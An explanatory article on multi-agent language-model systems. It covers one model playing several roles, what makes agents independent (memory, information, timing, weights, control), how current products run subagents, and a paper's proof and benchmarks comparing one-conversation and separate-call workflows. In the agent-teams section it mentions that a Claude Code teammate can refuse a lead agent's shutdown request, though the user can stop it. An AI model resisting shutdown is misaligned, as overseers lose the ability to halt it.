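# Simulated and Independent Agents in Multi-Agent AI Systems

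## How several roles can run on one language model

A multi-agent AI system is a program in which several AI agents work on one task: one plans, say, another writes code and a third looks for mistakes. An agent in this sense is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with instructions, a memory of what has happened so far and usually some tools. The agents carry separate names and job descriptions, so a reader of their exchanges easily pictures separate workers. Yet most current systems, according to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), are homogeneous workflows: every agent uses the same underlying model, and only the instructions, the tools and the place in the sequence change. (A heterogeneous workflow uses at least two different models.)

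Simulated agents are roles that one model plays in this way, without lasting private memory. Independent agents differ from one another in some identifiable way, such as what each remembers or who controls it. The distinction matters to anyone who relies on the number of agents, for example by treating a reviewer agent's approval as a second opinion.

### What happens in one call

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the strength of each connection between nodes a weight. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and they stay fixed afterward. A model that plays a planner in one call and a critic in the next uses the same weights for both.

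The model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Given "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a good model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". In symbols, the model computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where the tokens w₁ to wₙ are its input, called the context. To produce a whole reply, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, 2023).

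The program draws each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the network gives token i the score zᵢ, the token's probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. A low T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at zero the program always takes that token. In practice, some variation remains even at zero. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, ran the same test three times on OpenAI's GPT-4 at temperature zero, and with ordinary prompting the model scored 75.6, 74.4 and 73.1 percent. Two replies can therefore differ even when the model, the instructions and the context are the same.

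The model keeps nothing between calls, so earlier exchanges reach it only as text in its context. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface to its Claude models as "stateless", meaning that the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with each call. The developer can write the earlier replies instead of using Claude's. OpenAI also describes requests to its models as stateless. Both companies offer to store a conversation on their servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input.

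Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions as an example. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the chatbot hasn't picked an object and only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the person gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object. Having the model write the object down where the player can't see it solves this problem. Reasoning models now produce hidden text before they answer, and OpenAI asks developers who manage the conversation themselves to send that text back, in encrypted form, with the next request. A role can therefore keep a secret from one call to the next if the secret is written down and the program includes that text in the next call.

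A system prompt is text that the developer puts at the start of the context and that the model has learned to treat as standing instructions. It often contains a role prompt, an instruction to play a particular part. Tools are programs outside the model, such as a web search or a code interpreter. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the context. An orchestrator, which may be a few lines of code or another model, selects the next role and the text it receives.

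### A coder and a reviewer, call by call

Microsoft's *Reflection* tutorial for its AutoGen framework contains a complete small workflow with two roles. Both roles run on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the job took four calls.

In the first call, the context opened with the coder's role prompt: "You are a proficient coder. You write code to solve problems." The prompt also mentioned a reviewer to work with and asked for an answer under two headings, "Thoughts" and "Code". The task followed, a one-line request for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list. The context contained nothing else. The model returned two sentences of thoughts and a function whose working part was `sum(num for num in numbers if num % 2 == 0)`.

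The second call began with a different role prompt, "You are a code reviewer", which listed correctness, efficiency and safety as criteria and required a verdict of APPROVE or REVISE. Below it, the program filled in a template with the task after "The problem statement is:", the function after "The code is:" and nothing after "Previous feedback:". The template ended with a request to review the code and check whether it met any earlier feedback. The program left out the coder's thoughts, which were slightly wrong because they mentioned a list comprehension, a Python construct that the function does not use. The review was based on the code alone and named the right construct. The verdict was REVISE because the function did not check its input.

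For the third call, the program sent the coder's role prompt and the task again, followed by the coder's full first reply, labeled as the model's own earlier turn, and the review, labeled as a user message. These two messages were the coder's only access to its draft and to the reviewer's comments. The model then added a check that the input is a list of integers. For the fourth call, the program sent the reviewer's role prompt with the new code and the first review, but not the old code for comparison, and the model returned the verdict APPROVE.

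Apart from a setting that forces the reviewer's output into a structured format, the four calls differ only in the text that the program included:

| Text in the context | Call 1: draft | Call 2: review | Call 3: revision | Call 4: second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder's role prompt | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reviewer's role prompt | no | yes | no | yes |
| The task | yes | yes | yes | yes |
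| Coder's first thoughts | no | no | yes | no |
| First version of the code | no | yes | yes | no |
| First review | no | no | yes | yes |
| Second version of the code | no | no | no | yes |
| Tokens in | 101 | 163 | 421 | 420 |
| Tokens out | 88 | 235 | 119 | 153 |

The orchestrator here is plain code that stops the loop when it finds the word "approve" in the verdict. Neither role had a tool, so the function was never run. The model approved code it had written itself, based only on reading it.

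### Three ways to run the same roles

A developer could get much the same exchange from a single call by asking the model to write the coder's draft, the reviewer's objections and the revision as one script. Wang and colleagues' method, Solo Performance Prompting, works this way. Their prompt tells the model to begin by "identifying the participants who will contribute to solving the task" and then to write a discussion among them. A leading character, the AI Assistant, proposes an answer, collects criticism and revises until every participant is satisfied. The prompt shows the format with two worked examples, but the model chooses the participants. For a question about a pop singer's second album, it created a "Jay Chou Fan". Nothing outside the model enforces the turns, and the weaker model Llama 2 tended to stop after listing the participants, as if the user were to speak next. *When Single-Agent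 with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) applies the same approach to a pipeline for school mathematics problems, combining separate calls for a decomposer, a solver and a verifier into one.

Another arrangement keeps the calls separate but runs them all in one conversation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* describes a version in which the program keeps a single history. At each step, the program adds the next role's prompt to the end, calls the model and adds the reply. Developers who use Anthropic's recent models can insert a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as one at the start. Sharing one history can be faster and cheaper because the server can reuse its computation on the earlier text. But the reviewer's call would then include the coder's thoughts and role prompt.

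Microsoft's workflow uses the remaining approach, in which each role has its own calls and its own context. The developer has to write more code, and each call has to repeat shared text such as the task. But the program can give text to one role and keep it from another, which isn't possible with the script or the running conversation while the full history remains in the context.

A user usually sees only a transcript with names in front of the paragraphs, and either the program or the model can supply those names. Any of the three arrangements could have produced a draft, a review, a revision and an approval like Microsoft's. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* proves that under certain conditions, including a shared history, the running conversation and the separate calls are equally likely to produce any given transcript. The program's log gives more information than the transcript.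 Microsoft's log, for example, records four model calls and the token counts of each.

### Role-playing frameworks

The practice took shape in 2023, when *CAMEL*, by Li, Hammoud and colleagues, set two chat agents to work on a task with almost no human help. A person supplied an idea, such as a trading bot for the stock market, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. Another model call turned the idea into a specific task. The trader then gave instructions one at a time, and the programmer answered them. The paper's equations use separate symbols, F₁ and F₂, for the two agents' language models, but in the experiments both were GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agents differed in their system prompts, which were nearly mirror images of each other.

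Those prompts include the order "Never flip roles!" to prevent a problem seen in some conversations, where the assistant began giving instructions and the user began following them. In others, the two kept thanking each other or saying goodbye without end, and Li and colleagues capped the exchange at 40 messages. Such failures would be expected if only text defines a role, because each new message changes the text.

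Human judges preferred CAMEL's solutions in 76.3 percent of votes and a single GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in 10.4 percent. However, GPT-4, a more capable model, had first condensed each CAMEL conversation into a final solution and had not revised the single replies, so the comparison does not show how much the second role contributed.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT*, used role prompts to make ChatGPT act as an analyst, a coder and a tester, with each role reading the others' output from a shared "blackboard". To avoid needing a compiler and test cases, the researchers had the model simulate the testing and write a report instead of running tests. "Tester" therefore described the style of text the model was to produce, and a reader who assumed that the program ran tests would have been wrong about the step that mattered most for the code's reliability.

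Wang and colleagues' single-prompt method followed a few months later. CAMEL can run on one language model with more than one context, but they marked it in a table of rival methods as needing more than one model.

### What the word "agent" claims

In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) trace multi-agent systems to research of the 1980s and 1990s, where an intelligent agent reacts to its surroundings, takes the initiative and competes or cooperates with other agents. They argue that many language-model systems are called multi-agent but lack this autonomy and social interaction, because prompts script the roles and an orchestrator or a fixed workflow makes them cooperate. In AI safety, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out tasks with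 several uncertain steps and act on its environment, "with little to no human oversight". By contrast, Microsoft's reviewer gives one reply when the program calls it and does not control what happens next.

In *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?*, Goldberg (2024) takes seriously the view that this is only a dispute about words. In one example program, a "retrieval agent" fetches documents, a "relevance agent" filters them and a "summarization agent" summarizes them. If the three were renamed as tools of a single agent, the program would do exactly what it did before. Goldberg still thinks the name matters, because people who hear "multi-agent" credit simple systems with abilities they lack and stop looking for the abilities that separate agents could really have.

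Calling the coder and the reviewer "agents" may mean only that a program uses two role prompts, which anyone with the code can easily confirm. Often the word suggests more, for instance that the reviewer has its own information or would catch errors the coder tends to make. Those are claims about memory, access to text, timing and weights, and a transcript can look the same whether or not they are true. What would have to differ between the two roles for such claims to be true, and what evidence could show that difference?

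## What would make the agents independent

A company could make the reviewer in Microsoft's workflow more independent of the coder by changing any of five properties. It could give the reviewer private state, such as notes the coder never sees, or separate information, such as a test report the coder lacks. It could separate their timing by having the reviewer work while the coder is still writing, or give them different weights by running the reviewer on a different model. It could also have another firm operate the reviewer, so that the two agents have different goals or controlling parties. A developer can make most of these changes one at a time, so calling an agent "independent" means little unless the speaker says which property they mean.

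### Private state

Private state is memory that an agent keeps between calls and that other agents cannot read. A program provides it by putting the agent's stored text, usually its conversation history, back into only that agent's context.

Goldberg considers this the minimum for a multi-agent system. Separate modules, roles, prompts and tools, parallel calls, several opinions, and different models are not enough, because a single agent can have all of them. It can call two tools at once, merge three draft summaries, or use a cheap model for easy steps and an expensive one for hard steps. Goldberg suggests a test from programming. If a developer could easily write each "agent" as a function with no access to outside variables, the system is only modular.

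In one of Goldberg's examples, a coding agent asks a web-search agent for documentation. The search agent takes several steps to find it, returns it and loses its history. When the coding agent later needs documentation for another package, the search agent starts without any record of the first request. Each agent runs a loop with tools, but the exchange between them is an ordinary function call. If the search agent kept its history, it could answer a request for "more of the same", though old requests might confuse it.

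Goldberg draws the same contrast with a coder and a verifier. A verifier that starts afresh sees only the current version of the code, while one with private state also has its earlier comments, and perhaps the previous version and the results of an automatic analysis it ran before commenting. The verifier with private state could notice, for example, that the coder had answered one complaint by undoing the fix for another.

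Microsoft's reviewer falls between these cases. Its second call included its first review, so it kept some memory, but the coder had received the same review. Apart from the role prompt, the coder had already seen or written everything in the reviewer's context.

The programming test has a weakness, which Goldberg concedes in a footnote. A function can return its memory along with its result, and the surrounding program can pass that memory back at the next call. Goldberg calls this a common technique in large systems and asks readers to treat it as a cheat. But developers who manage conversations themselves use this technique with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so ruling it out would exclude many agents that have a memory. A better test is which agents can read the stored text. If every agent can, Goldberg counts the system as a single agent, and possibly a stronger one. For example, a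 search agent that knows what the coder has been doing can choose better search terms.

Private state lets an agent keep a secret over time. Goldberg imagines negotiators that are copies of one another and need to differ only in the range of offers they accept. Each picks its range in an internal dialogue at the start, and from then on sees its own range and everyone's proposals, but not the other ranges.

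### Separate information

Two agents have separate information when one's context contains facts about the task that the other's lacks. This doesn't require memory, since Microsoft's reviewer lacked the coder's thoughts even on its first call. A program can separate the agents' information by choosing the text each one receives or by giving them access to different files and tools.

Older research on multi-agent systems calls such a setting partially observable, meaning that each agent gets its own partial view of its surroundings. La Malfa and colleagues warn that when this separation exists only in the instructions, language models tend to use all the information they have access to, without distinguishing their own information from that of other agents. If that is right, telling a model to play a character who doesn't know a fact is a poor substitute for leaving the fact out of its context.

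In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the main conversation can start subagents to handle particular tasks. A new subagent gets a fresh context without the earlier conversation, and Claude writes it a summary of the task. A "fork", by contrast, is a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. In OpenAI's Multi-agent feature, the model that starts a subagent decides how much of the conversation to pass on. Two runs of the same product can therefore differ in how much context their agents share. Even a fresh context gives a reviewer only limited independence, because the model that did the work may also write the reviewer's instructions and carry its own assumptions into them.

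Separation also has a drawback, which *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls a "coordination tax". A single agent has its whole history available at every step, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages and loses some of it.

### Separate timing

Agents have separate timing when each can act without waiting for the others to finish. Ordinary parallel calls don't provide separate timing. A program that sends three questions at once and waits for three answers saves time, but no agent has to deal with anything unexpected.

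Goldberg's stronger case comes from the actor model, an established way of designing programs with many simultaneous parts. An actor sends a message and keeps working without waiting for a reply. Messages from others may arrive in the middle of its work, and it can answer, ignore or reject them. All the actors also change the same environment while they work. Goldberg thinks this would be much harder for a single agent to imitate than private memory, and mentions multiplayer games without turns as one of the few places where developers had tried it.

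*ROAR* (2026), a benchmark based on multiplayer shooter games, implements such a setting. The game runs in its own thread, separately from the agents, and moves forward at a fixed interval whether or not they have finished reasoning. At every step, the program checks each agent's buffer. If it contains a valid action, the program carries out the action and clears the buffer. Otherwise, the program uses a default action. The program then writes a new, numbered observation for each agent. A slow agent misses its chance to choose a move but doesn't hold up the others.

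Agents can have separate timing without private state or different models. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) run several copies of a Qwen model at the same time. Each copy writes to its own block of memory, and the developer decides which other blocks it can read. In one example, a "thinker" works on a problem while a "writer" reads the unfinished reasoning and summarizes it for the user. Two copies can also read each other's blocks while both are still writing. The resulting memory is "not equivalent to any sequential inference", meaning that running the model one token at a time would not have produced it. The researchers found that the model could still use it.

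Agents like these can respond to an alarm or an interruption while busy with something else, but they can also get in each other's way. In an example from La Malfa and colleagues, an agent receives new data before it has processed the last batch, so the system must either store the new data or ask the sender to wait. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a file lock that stops two agents from claiming the same task, and warns that two agents that edit the same file will overwrite each other's work.

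### Different weights or training

Agents have different weights when their calls go to different models. *Dr. MAS* (2026), a paper on training teams of agents, describes two options. The developer can give every agent the same weights, so that only the role prompts differ, or train separate weights for different subtasks. In both cases, a single reward scores the whole team's work, so agents with different weights can still have the same goal.

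The main reasons to use different models are lower cost, specialized skill and the hope that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes. How many it catches depends on how often different models fail on the same questions, which a later section covers. Two models from one company may share much of their training, so different model names alone are weak evidence of independence.

An agent can keep its memory while its weights change. In Claude Code, a user can list fallback models for a subagent, so that if its usual model is unavailable, it finishes its task on a replacement. This supports Goldberg's view that nothing ties an agent to one model.

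Agents can also be given a different kind of training. La Malfa and colleagues point out that companies train language models mostly to answer users, not to deal with other agents, and that role prompts don't make up for this. They propose training models from the start in situations that call for cooperation and competition.

### Different goals or controlling parties

A role prompt can give an agent a goal of its own. In one of Anthropic's examples for agent teams, the user asks for a teammate "playing devil's advocate", and in another the user asks five teammates to disprove each other's theories about a software fault. But one user assigned all of these goals and can change them. A teammate in Claude Code can refuse the lead agent's request to shut down and give its reasons, but the user can stop it by pressing a key.

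Separate control means that a different person or organization decides what each agent does, holds its records and can switch it off. Neither side can then settle a disagreement by rewriting the other agent's instructions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) mentions agents from different labs with competing interests as a longer-run possibility, and says the systems it reviews mostly serve one user or come from one provider. Separate control doesn't guarantee different weights, since two competing firms could rent the same model.

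Anthropic's rules for agent teams also distinguish between what an agent says and what its user has authorized. When one Claude agent writes to another, the software labels the message as coming from another Claude session, not the user. An agent cannot give permission on the user's behalf or get around a refusal by passing the forbidden action to a teammate. These rules treat the agents as separate speakers, although they may all run on one model for one person.

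### What the older field asked for

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) repeats the classical definition of autonomy, in which agents act without direct intervention by humans or others and "have control over their own actions and internal state". Few role-playing workflows would meet this definition, because the program controls both when a role runs and what its history contains.

La Malfa and colleagues accept that language models meet two of the three classical requirements, because the models react to their surroundings and can take the initiative. In their view, the models lack the third, social behavior, which includes understanding other agents' goals, negotiating and winning their cooperation. They cite research in which 37 percent of failures in multi-agent systems came from misalignment or poor coordination between agents.

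La Malfa and colleagues also want a shared environment outside the agents that all of them can perceive and change. Older designs assumed little about what kind of agent would enter the environment, so a robot, a planning program and a person could all take part. But most of the roughly 110 evaluation papers on language-model agents that they examined represent the environment as text. They also criticize the evidence for emergent behavior, meaning behavior of a group that its members lack individually. More than 60 papers mention it, and only a few of those define a clear way to measure it.

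In their best-known count, they found 22 works from 2022 to 2025 that explicitly model or discuss asynchronous interaction. For comparison, they point to a public reading list of more than 1,400 articles on language-model agents. Someone else compiled that list, and it is not the sample they searched, so 22 out of 1,400 is not the share of works that address asynchrony. The count of 22 may also be too high, because it includes CAMEL and the self-collaboration study by Dong and colleagues, in both of which the agents take turns.

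La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge the obvious reply to their critique, that a simple orchestrator is enough for the work companies want done. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all build their tools on that assumption. The reply is a good one if all that matters is finishing the task. Their critique of timing is also partly out of date, since several commercial tools now let agents run in the background and exchange messages while they work.

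### A strict definition and a loose one

Many researchers use the word more freely than Goldberg does. Kim and colleagues describe an agent as a language model with a set of actions it can take with tools, an internal memory and a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. A multi-agent system has at least two such agents, which communicate through messages, shared memory or an orchestrator. A model that criticizes its own draft doesn't qualify, because it makes all its decisions in a single loop.

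Under this definition, a function call can count as an agent. Goldberg's forgetful search agent has a model, tools, a rule for choosing actions and a memory while it runs, and it exchanges messages with the coding agent. Kim and colleagues require an agent to have a memory, but the memory doesn't have to outlast the task. The orchestrator's settings determine whether it persists from one round to the next. In their "Independent" design, the agents never communicate with each other, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. Several copies of one model with the same tools and instructions fit that description.

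The loose definition is still useful. Anyone with the code can apply it, and it suits Kim and colleagues' comparison of how different arrangements of calls perform (a later section reports their results). Separate contexts can matter even when agents retain nothing afterward. For example, Anthropic recommends subagents for tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results and logs.

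Goldberg's criterion has the opposite problem. Suppose a coder runs on one company's model and a reviewer runs on another's, and the reviewer starts each review with no memory of earlier ones. Goldberg would call this a single agent that uses two models, or an ensemble if the system combines their opinions. But the difference in training may be more useful than memory to someone who wants a second opinion. Two copies of one model with private notes would meet Goldberg's criterion, but they might still overlook the same bug.

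Whether the criterion is wrong to exclude the mixed team depends on what the term "multi-agent" is for. Goldberg wants to draw attention to behavior that needs lasting secrets, such as bargaining, and argues that people should study ensembles as ensembles. That is reasonable, but it means a reader can't tell from the term whether a reviewer's approval counts as separate evidence. To judge that, the reader needs to know what the reviewer saw and which model it ran on.

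### How current products run many agents

In August 2025, Epoch AI described two common designs for multi-agent systems. Grok 4 Heavy and OpenAI's o3-pro ran several instances on the same problem. Claude Research split a question into subtasks for different instances, and Anthropic had fixed their roles in long prompts. Epoch AI expected that future models would decide how many agents to start instead of relying on such fixed roles.

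OpenAI's Multi-agent feature, now in beta for its newest models, does roughly that. A "root" agent can start subagents, send them messages, give them further tasks, interrupt them and combine their results. By default, three subagents can be active at once, and there is no fixed limit on how many the root agent and its subagents can start in total. All the agents use the same model and tools, and OpenAI adds an instruction telling them that they are "equally intelligent and capable". Each keeps its own context, even after an interruption. The messages between agents are encrypted, so a developer can see only the sender and recipient of each one.

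Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, allows more variety. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives an example of three agents reviewing a proposed code change, each using a different OpenAI model. The agents work in parallel, and when many are running, Codex waits for all the requested results before it answers. The page doesn't specify how much of the main conversation a new agent receives. Users can also assign display names such as Atlas, Delta and Echo to copies of one reviewer, but OpenAI describes these names as "presentation-only".

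In Claude Code, subagents usually run in the background, up to 20 at a time by default, and can start subagents of their own. Each new subagent begins without a history, but Claude can resume an old one with its full record of tool calls, results and reasoning. A user can also give a subagent a memory folder that lasts across conversations, though the recommended setting shares that folder with the whole project, so the memory isn't private. For work with fixed steps, Anthropic offers workflows in which a script holds the plan instead of Claude.

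In agent teams, an experimental option that is off by default, each teammate is a separate Claude Code session with its own context, and teammates can write to each other directly. They normally run on the lead's model unless the user chooses another. In its example of the software fault, Anthropic says that a theory that survives attack by "multiple independent investigators" is much more likely to be correct, but its guide offers no measurements to support this. The example prompt names no model, so by default the investigators would be five copies of the same one, independent in their contexts and timing. Claude Code stores transcripts and team mailboxes as files on the user's computer, so their privacy depends on which files the other agents are allowed to open.

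xAI's documentation is the least informative. According to *Multi Agent*, a request to xAI's Grok model starts 4 or 16 agents that discuss the question, and a leader writes the answer. Developers who use OpenAI's software kit to reach Grok choose the number of agents through a setting called "reasoning effort". *Multi Agent* says that agents specialize and that each contributes its own perspective, but not whether they share weights, what each one sees of the others' work or whether any can withhold information from the rest. By default, the user gets only the leader's tool calls and final answer. The other agents' work is available in encrypted form, which hides it from the user but not necessarily from the agents themselves.

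The table places these products among simpler and more separate designs. "Not stated" means the maker's page about the feature doesn't give the answer.

| System | Private state | Separate information | Separate timing | Different weights | Different goals or controlling parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-prompt script, such as Solo Performance Prompting | No | No | No | No | Goals only as written in the script; one user |
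| Microsoft's coder and reviewer | No; the coder also has the saved review | Yes; the program selects the text | No | No | Different role prompts; one developer |
| Coder and reviewer on two models, starting afresh each time | No | Yes, if the program selects the text | No | Yes | Different role prompts; one developer |
| OpenAI's Codex subagents | Threads can receive follow-up instructions; privacy not stated | Amount of shared conversation not stated | Parallel, but Codex waits for results | Optional | Different instructions; one user |
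| OpenAI's Multi-agent feature | Yes; each agent keeps its own context | Adjustable | Yes | No | Different tasks; one developer |
| Anthropic's Claude Code subagents | Only if Claude resumes them or the user adds a memory; depends on file access | Yes, except for forks | Yes, by default | Optional | Different instructions; one user |
| Anthropic's agent teams | Yes, within a session; depends on file access | Yes, though all load the same project files | Yes | Optional | Goals can conflict; one user |
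| xAI's multi-agent Grok | Not stated | Not stated | May run in parallel; details not stated | Not stated | Agents specialize; one user |
| Agents run by different organizations | Each organization decides | Each organization decides | Usually possible | Possible, but both may use the same model | Yes |

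## When one model can reproduce a multi-agent workflow

If two agents share their weights, take turns and have no private state, one agent that plays both roles should be able to replace them. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* gives a proof of this and reports experiments. The proof is sound but establishes less than it seems to, and the program in the experiments differs from the one in the proof.

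### The proposition and its proof

The researchers describe a workflow as a directed graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Each point is an agent, defined by a language model b, a system prompt p and a set of tools τ. The arrows determine which agent can follow which, under what conditions and with what messages. In Microsoft's workflow, the coder would be GPT-4o mini with the coder's role prompt and no tools. One arrow would lead from the coder to the reviewer, and another back to the coder if the reviewer's verdict is REVISE. The workflow is homogeneous because both agents use the same model.

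Let h₀ be the task and hₜ the history after step t. At each step, a routing rule uses the previous history, hₜ₋₁, to pick an agent iₜ and possibly a tool action aₜ. The program calls the model with that agent's prompt and the history, receives a message mₜ, runs the tool action if one was picked, and adds the message and any tool result to the history. The transcript is the full record of these steps.

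The proposed replacement is a simulator with a single conversation. At each step, it sets the system message to the prompt of the chosen role, supplies the same history and calls the same model with the same settings. According to the proposition, the simulator and the separate agents produce any given transcript with the same probability under three conditions:

1. A tool always has the same effect when it gets the same input. (A web search whose results change by the hour would break this condition.)
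2. The routing rule depends only on the visible history and the tools' results.
3. The program picks each token by a fixed rule, such as always taking the likeliest one, or both procedures use the same random numbers.

The proof is by induction. Both procedures start from the same task, h₀. Suppose that after t − 1 steps they are equally likely to have reached any particular history. From that history, the routing rule picks the next agent with the same probability in both. The model then receives the same prompt and the same history, so it assigns the same probability to every possible reply, and the tool returns the same result. The two procedures are therefore equally likely to reach any particular history after t steps as well, and repeating the argument covers the whole transcript. In symbols, the probability of a transcript that contains the correct tool results is

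P(transcript) = ∏ₜ π(iₜ, aₜ | hₜ₋₁) · b(mₜ | pᵢₜ, hₜ₋₁),

where π is the routing rule and pᵢₜ is the prompt of the agent chosen at step t. Every factor is the same for both procedures.

This is nearly trivial, because both procedures make the same calls. A model that keeps nothing between calls gives the same probabilities whether the program treats its requests as coming from one agent or from five. Microsoft's orchestrator, for example, sends four requests to GPT-4o mini, and the program can accurately be described as "two agents" or "one agent with two roles". The third condition is stricter than the proposition requires. If both procedures sample tokens from the same probabilities, any given transcript is equally likely under either one. Sharing the random numbers also makes a particular run come out word for word the same.

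The demanding part of the proposition is the requirement that the history be the same. Microsoft's reviewer never received the coder's thoughts, so a faithful simulator would have to leave them out of the reviewer's call too. The program could do that easily, but the model would then no longer be reading one continuous conversation. (Agents that hide information from each other raise further problems, which the next section covers.)

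### The program in the experiments

In their experiments, the researchers used the running conversation described earlier, adding each new role prompt as if a user had sent it. The second call in Microsoft's workflow would then contain the coder's prompt, the task, the coder's thoughts and the code, in that order, with the reviewer's prompt last instead of first. The model might respond differently to this text, so the induction fails at the second step. The proof covers a running conversation only if the separate agents would have received the same text in the same order, including the old role prompts.

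The change matters most in workflows that depend on separate attempts. Many of the tested workflows came from *AFlow* (2024), a method that has a language model write and revise workflows. One of its published workflows for Python problems requests three solutions in separate calls, selects one and tests it. In a running conversation, the model would have its first solution in context when it wrote the second, and might repeat it.

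A small experiment gives some direct evidence that leftover context affects a review. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. A second review in the session that had produced the work scored 21.7 percent, while a review in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent. However, these two conditions also differed in the language of the reviews, and the fresh session's score was not statistically significantly higher than the 27.1 percent for a single review in the original session.

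### How close the scores were

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* compares the two ways of running a workflow on six public benchmarks. It uses workflows from AFlow and from OneFlow, the paper's own search method, which adds a second model to criticize each design and reduce its cost. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, averaged over three runs. Programming scores are the percentage of problems solved on the first try, mathematics scores are the percentage solved, and the last two rows are F1 scores for the answers.

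| Benchmark | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
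| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

The researchers conclude that one agent "matches or slightly exceeds" the separate agents. That is a fair description of OneFlow, where the two versions are never more than 0.7 points apart, but AFlow's workflows did worse on four of the six benchmarks when run in one conversation. On HotpotQA, the score fell from 72.1 to 68.4, far more than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1). Average output also fell, from 871 to 655 tokens, which would be surprising if the model had received the same calls. One possible cause is that attempts that had been separate now shared a conversation. But the researchers ran AFlow's search again, so their HotpotQA workflow may not have resembled the published ones.

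OneFlow's closer agreement may partly reflect how small its workflows are. On HumanEval they produced about 200 tokens of output, compared with about 1,900 for AFlow's, so there was less earlier text to carry over. On HotpotQA, OneFlow's two versions have the same score, token counts and cost, as one would expect if the workflow had only one call and so nothing to merge.

With the open model Qwen-3 8B, the largest difference instead favored the single conversation. AFlow's score on HumanEval rose from 86.8 percent with separate calls to 90.5 percent in one conversation, while OneFlow's rose from 87.0 to 87.4 percent. The test set has 131 problems, so AFlow solved about five more. Average input grew by 967 tokens because the conversation kept all the earlier text, and some of that text may have helped.

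The researchers credit OneFlow's slight gains with GPT-4o mini to sharing the model's cache, which they say gives the agent more context. But a cache only stores computations on text the program has already included. The extra context comes from keeping the old text, which a developer could also do with separate calls. Both the rise with Qwen and the fall on HotpotQA suggest that the running conversation is a different system that often happens to score about the same. That makes it a useful baseline for testing whether a team of agents is worth its cost, but the proposition doesn't guarantee how it will perform.

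### The pilot with two models

The researchers also had AFlow design workflows that used both GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. These mixed workflows scored 75.1 on HotpotQA and 55.7 on MATH, compared with 74.7 and 55.6 for the best single-model workflows. Both leads are smaller than the variation between runs. The two approaches tied on GSM8K, and the mixed workflows trailed on the other three benchmarks, including a 5.1-point gap on HumanEval. The researchers conclude that the performance of the best single-model workflow largely limits how well a mixed one can perform.

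That conclusion is too broad for a pilot study, and the researchers acknowledge that the workflows weren't fully optimized. AFlow had 20 rounds to search a larger space of designs, and it was instructed to give both models meaningful roles, which discouraged it from dropping the weaker one. The comparison also uses the best single-model result for each benchmark, chosen after the fact. On DROP, for example, the mixed workflow scored 85.5, below Claude 3.5 Haiku's best score of 87.5 but above GPT-4o mini's best of 83.1. A developer who didn't know in advance which model was better at DROP might reasonably have preferred the mixture.

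One model cannot simulate a truly mixed workflow because a different model assigns different probabilities to the next token, so the factors in the proposition's product no longer match. This is a better reason than the one the researchers give, that different models can't share a cache, because it would hold even if no cache existed.

### What the key-value cache saves

The cost argument depends on the key-value cache. For each token, a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, computes a "key", which is used to calculate the token's relevance to later tokens, and a "value", which holds the information passed to them. Later text doesn't change the keys and values of earlier text, so the server can store them in the cache instead of recomputing them.

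Suppose a workflow makes three calls. The first contains a task of 1,000 tokens, and each later call contains everything before it plus 500 new tokens. Without reuse, the server encodes 1,000 + 1,500 + 2,000 = 4,500 tokens. With reuse, it encodes the task once and then only the additions, or 1,000 + 500 + 500 = 2,000 tokens. In general, if Lₜ is the length of the input at step t and ΔLₜ is the length of the new part, the amount of encoding grows with the sum of the Lₜ without reuse and with the sum of the ΔLₜ when there is reuse. In both cases, the server must also generate the replies. The gap widens quickly in longer workflows, and ten calls that follow this pattern would require encoding 32,500 tokens without reuse and 5,500 with it.

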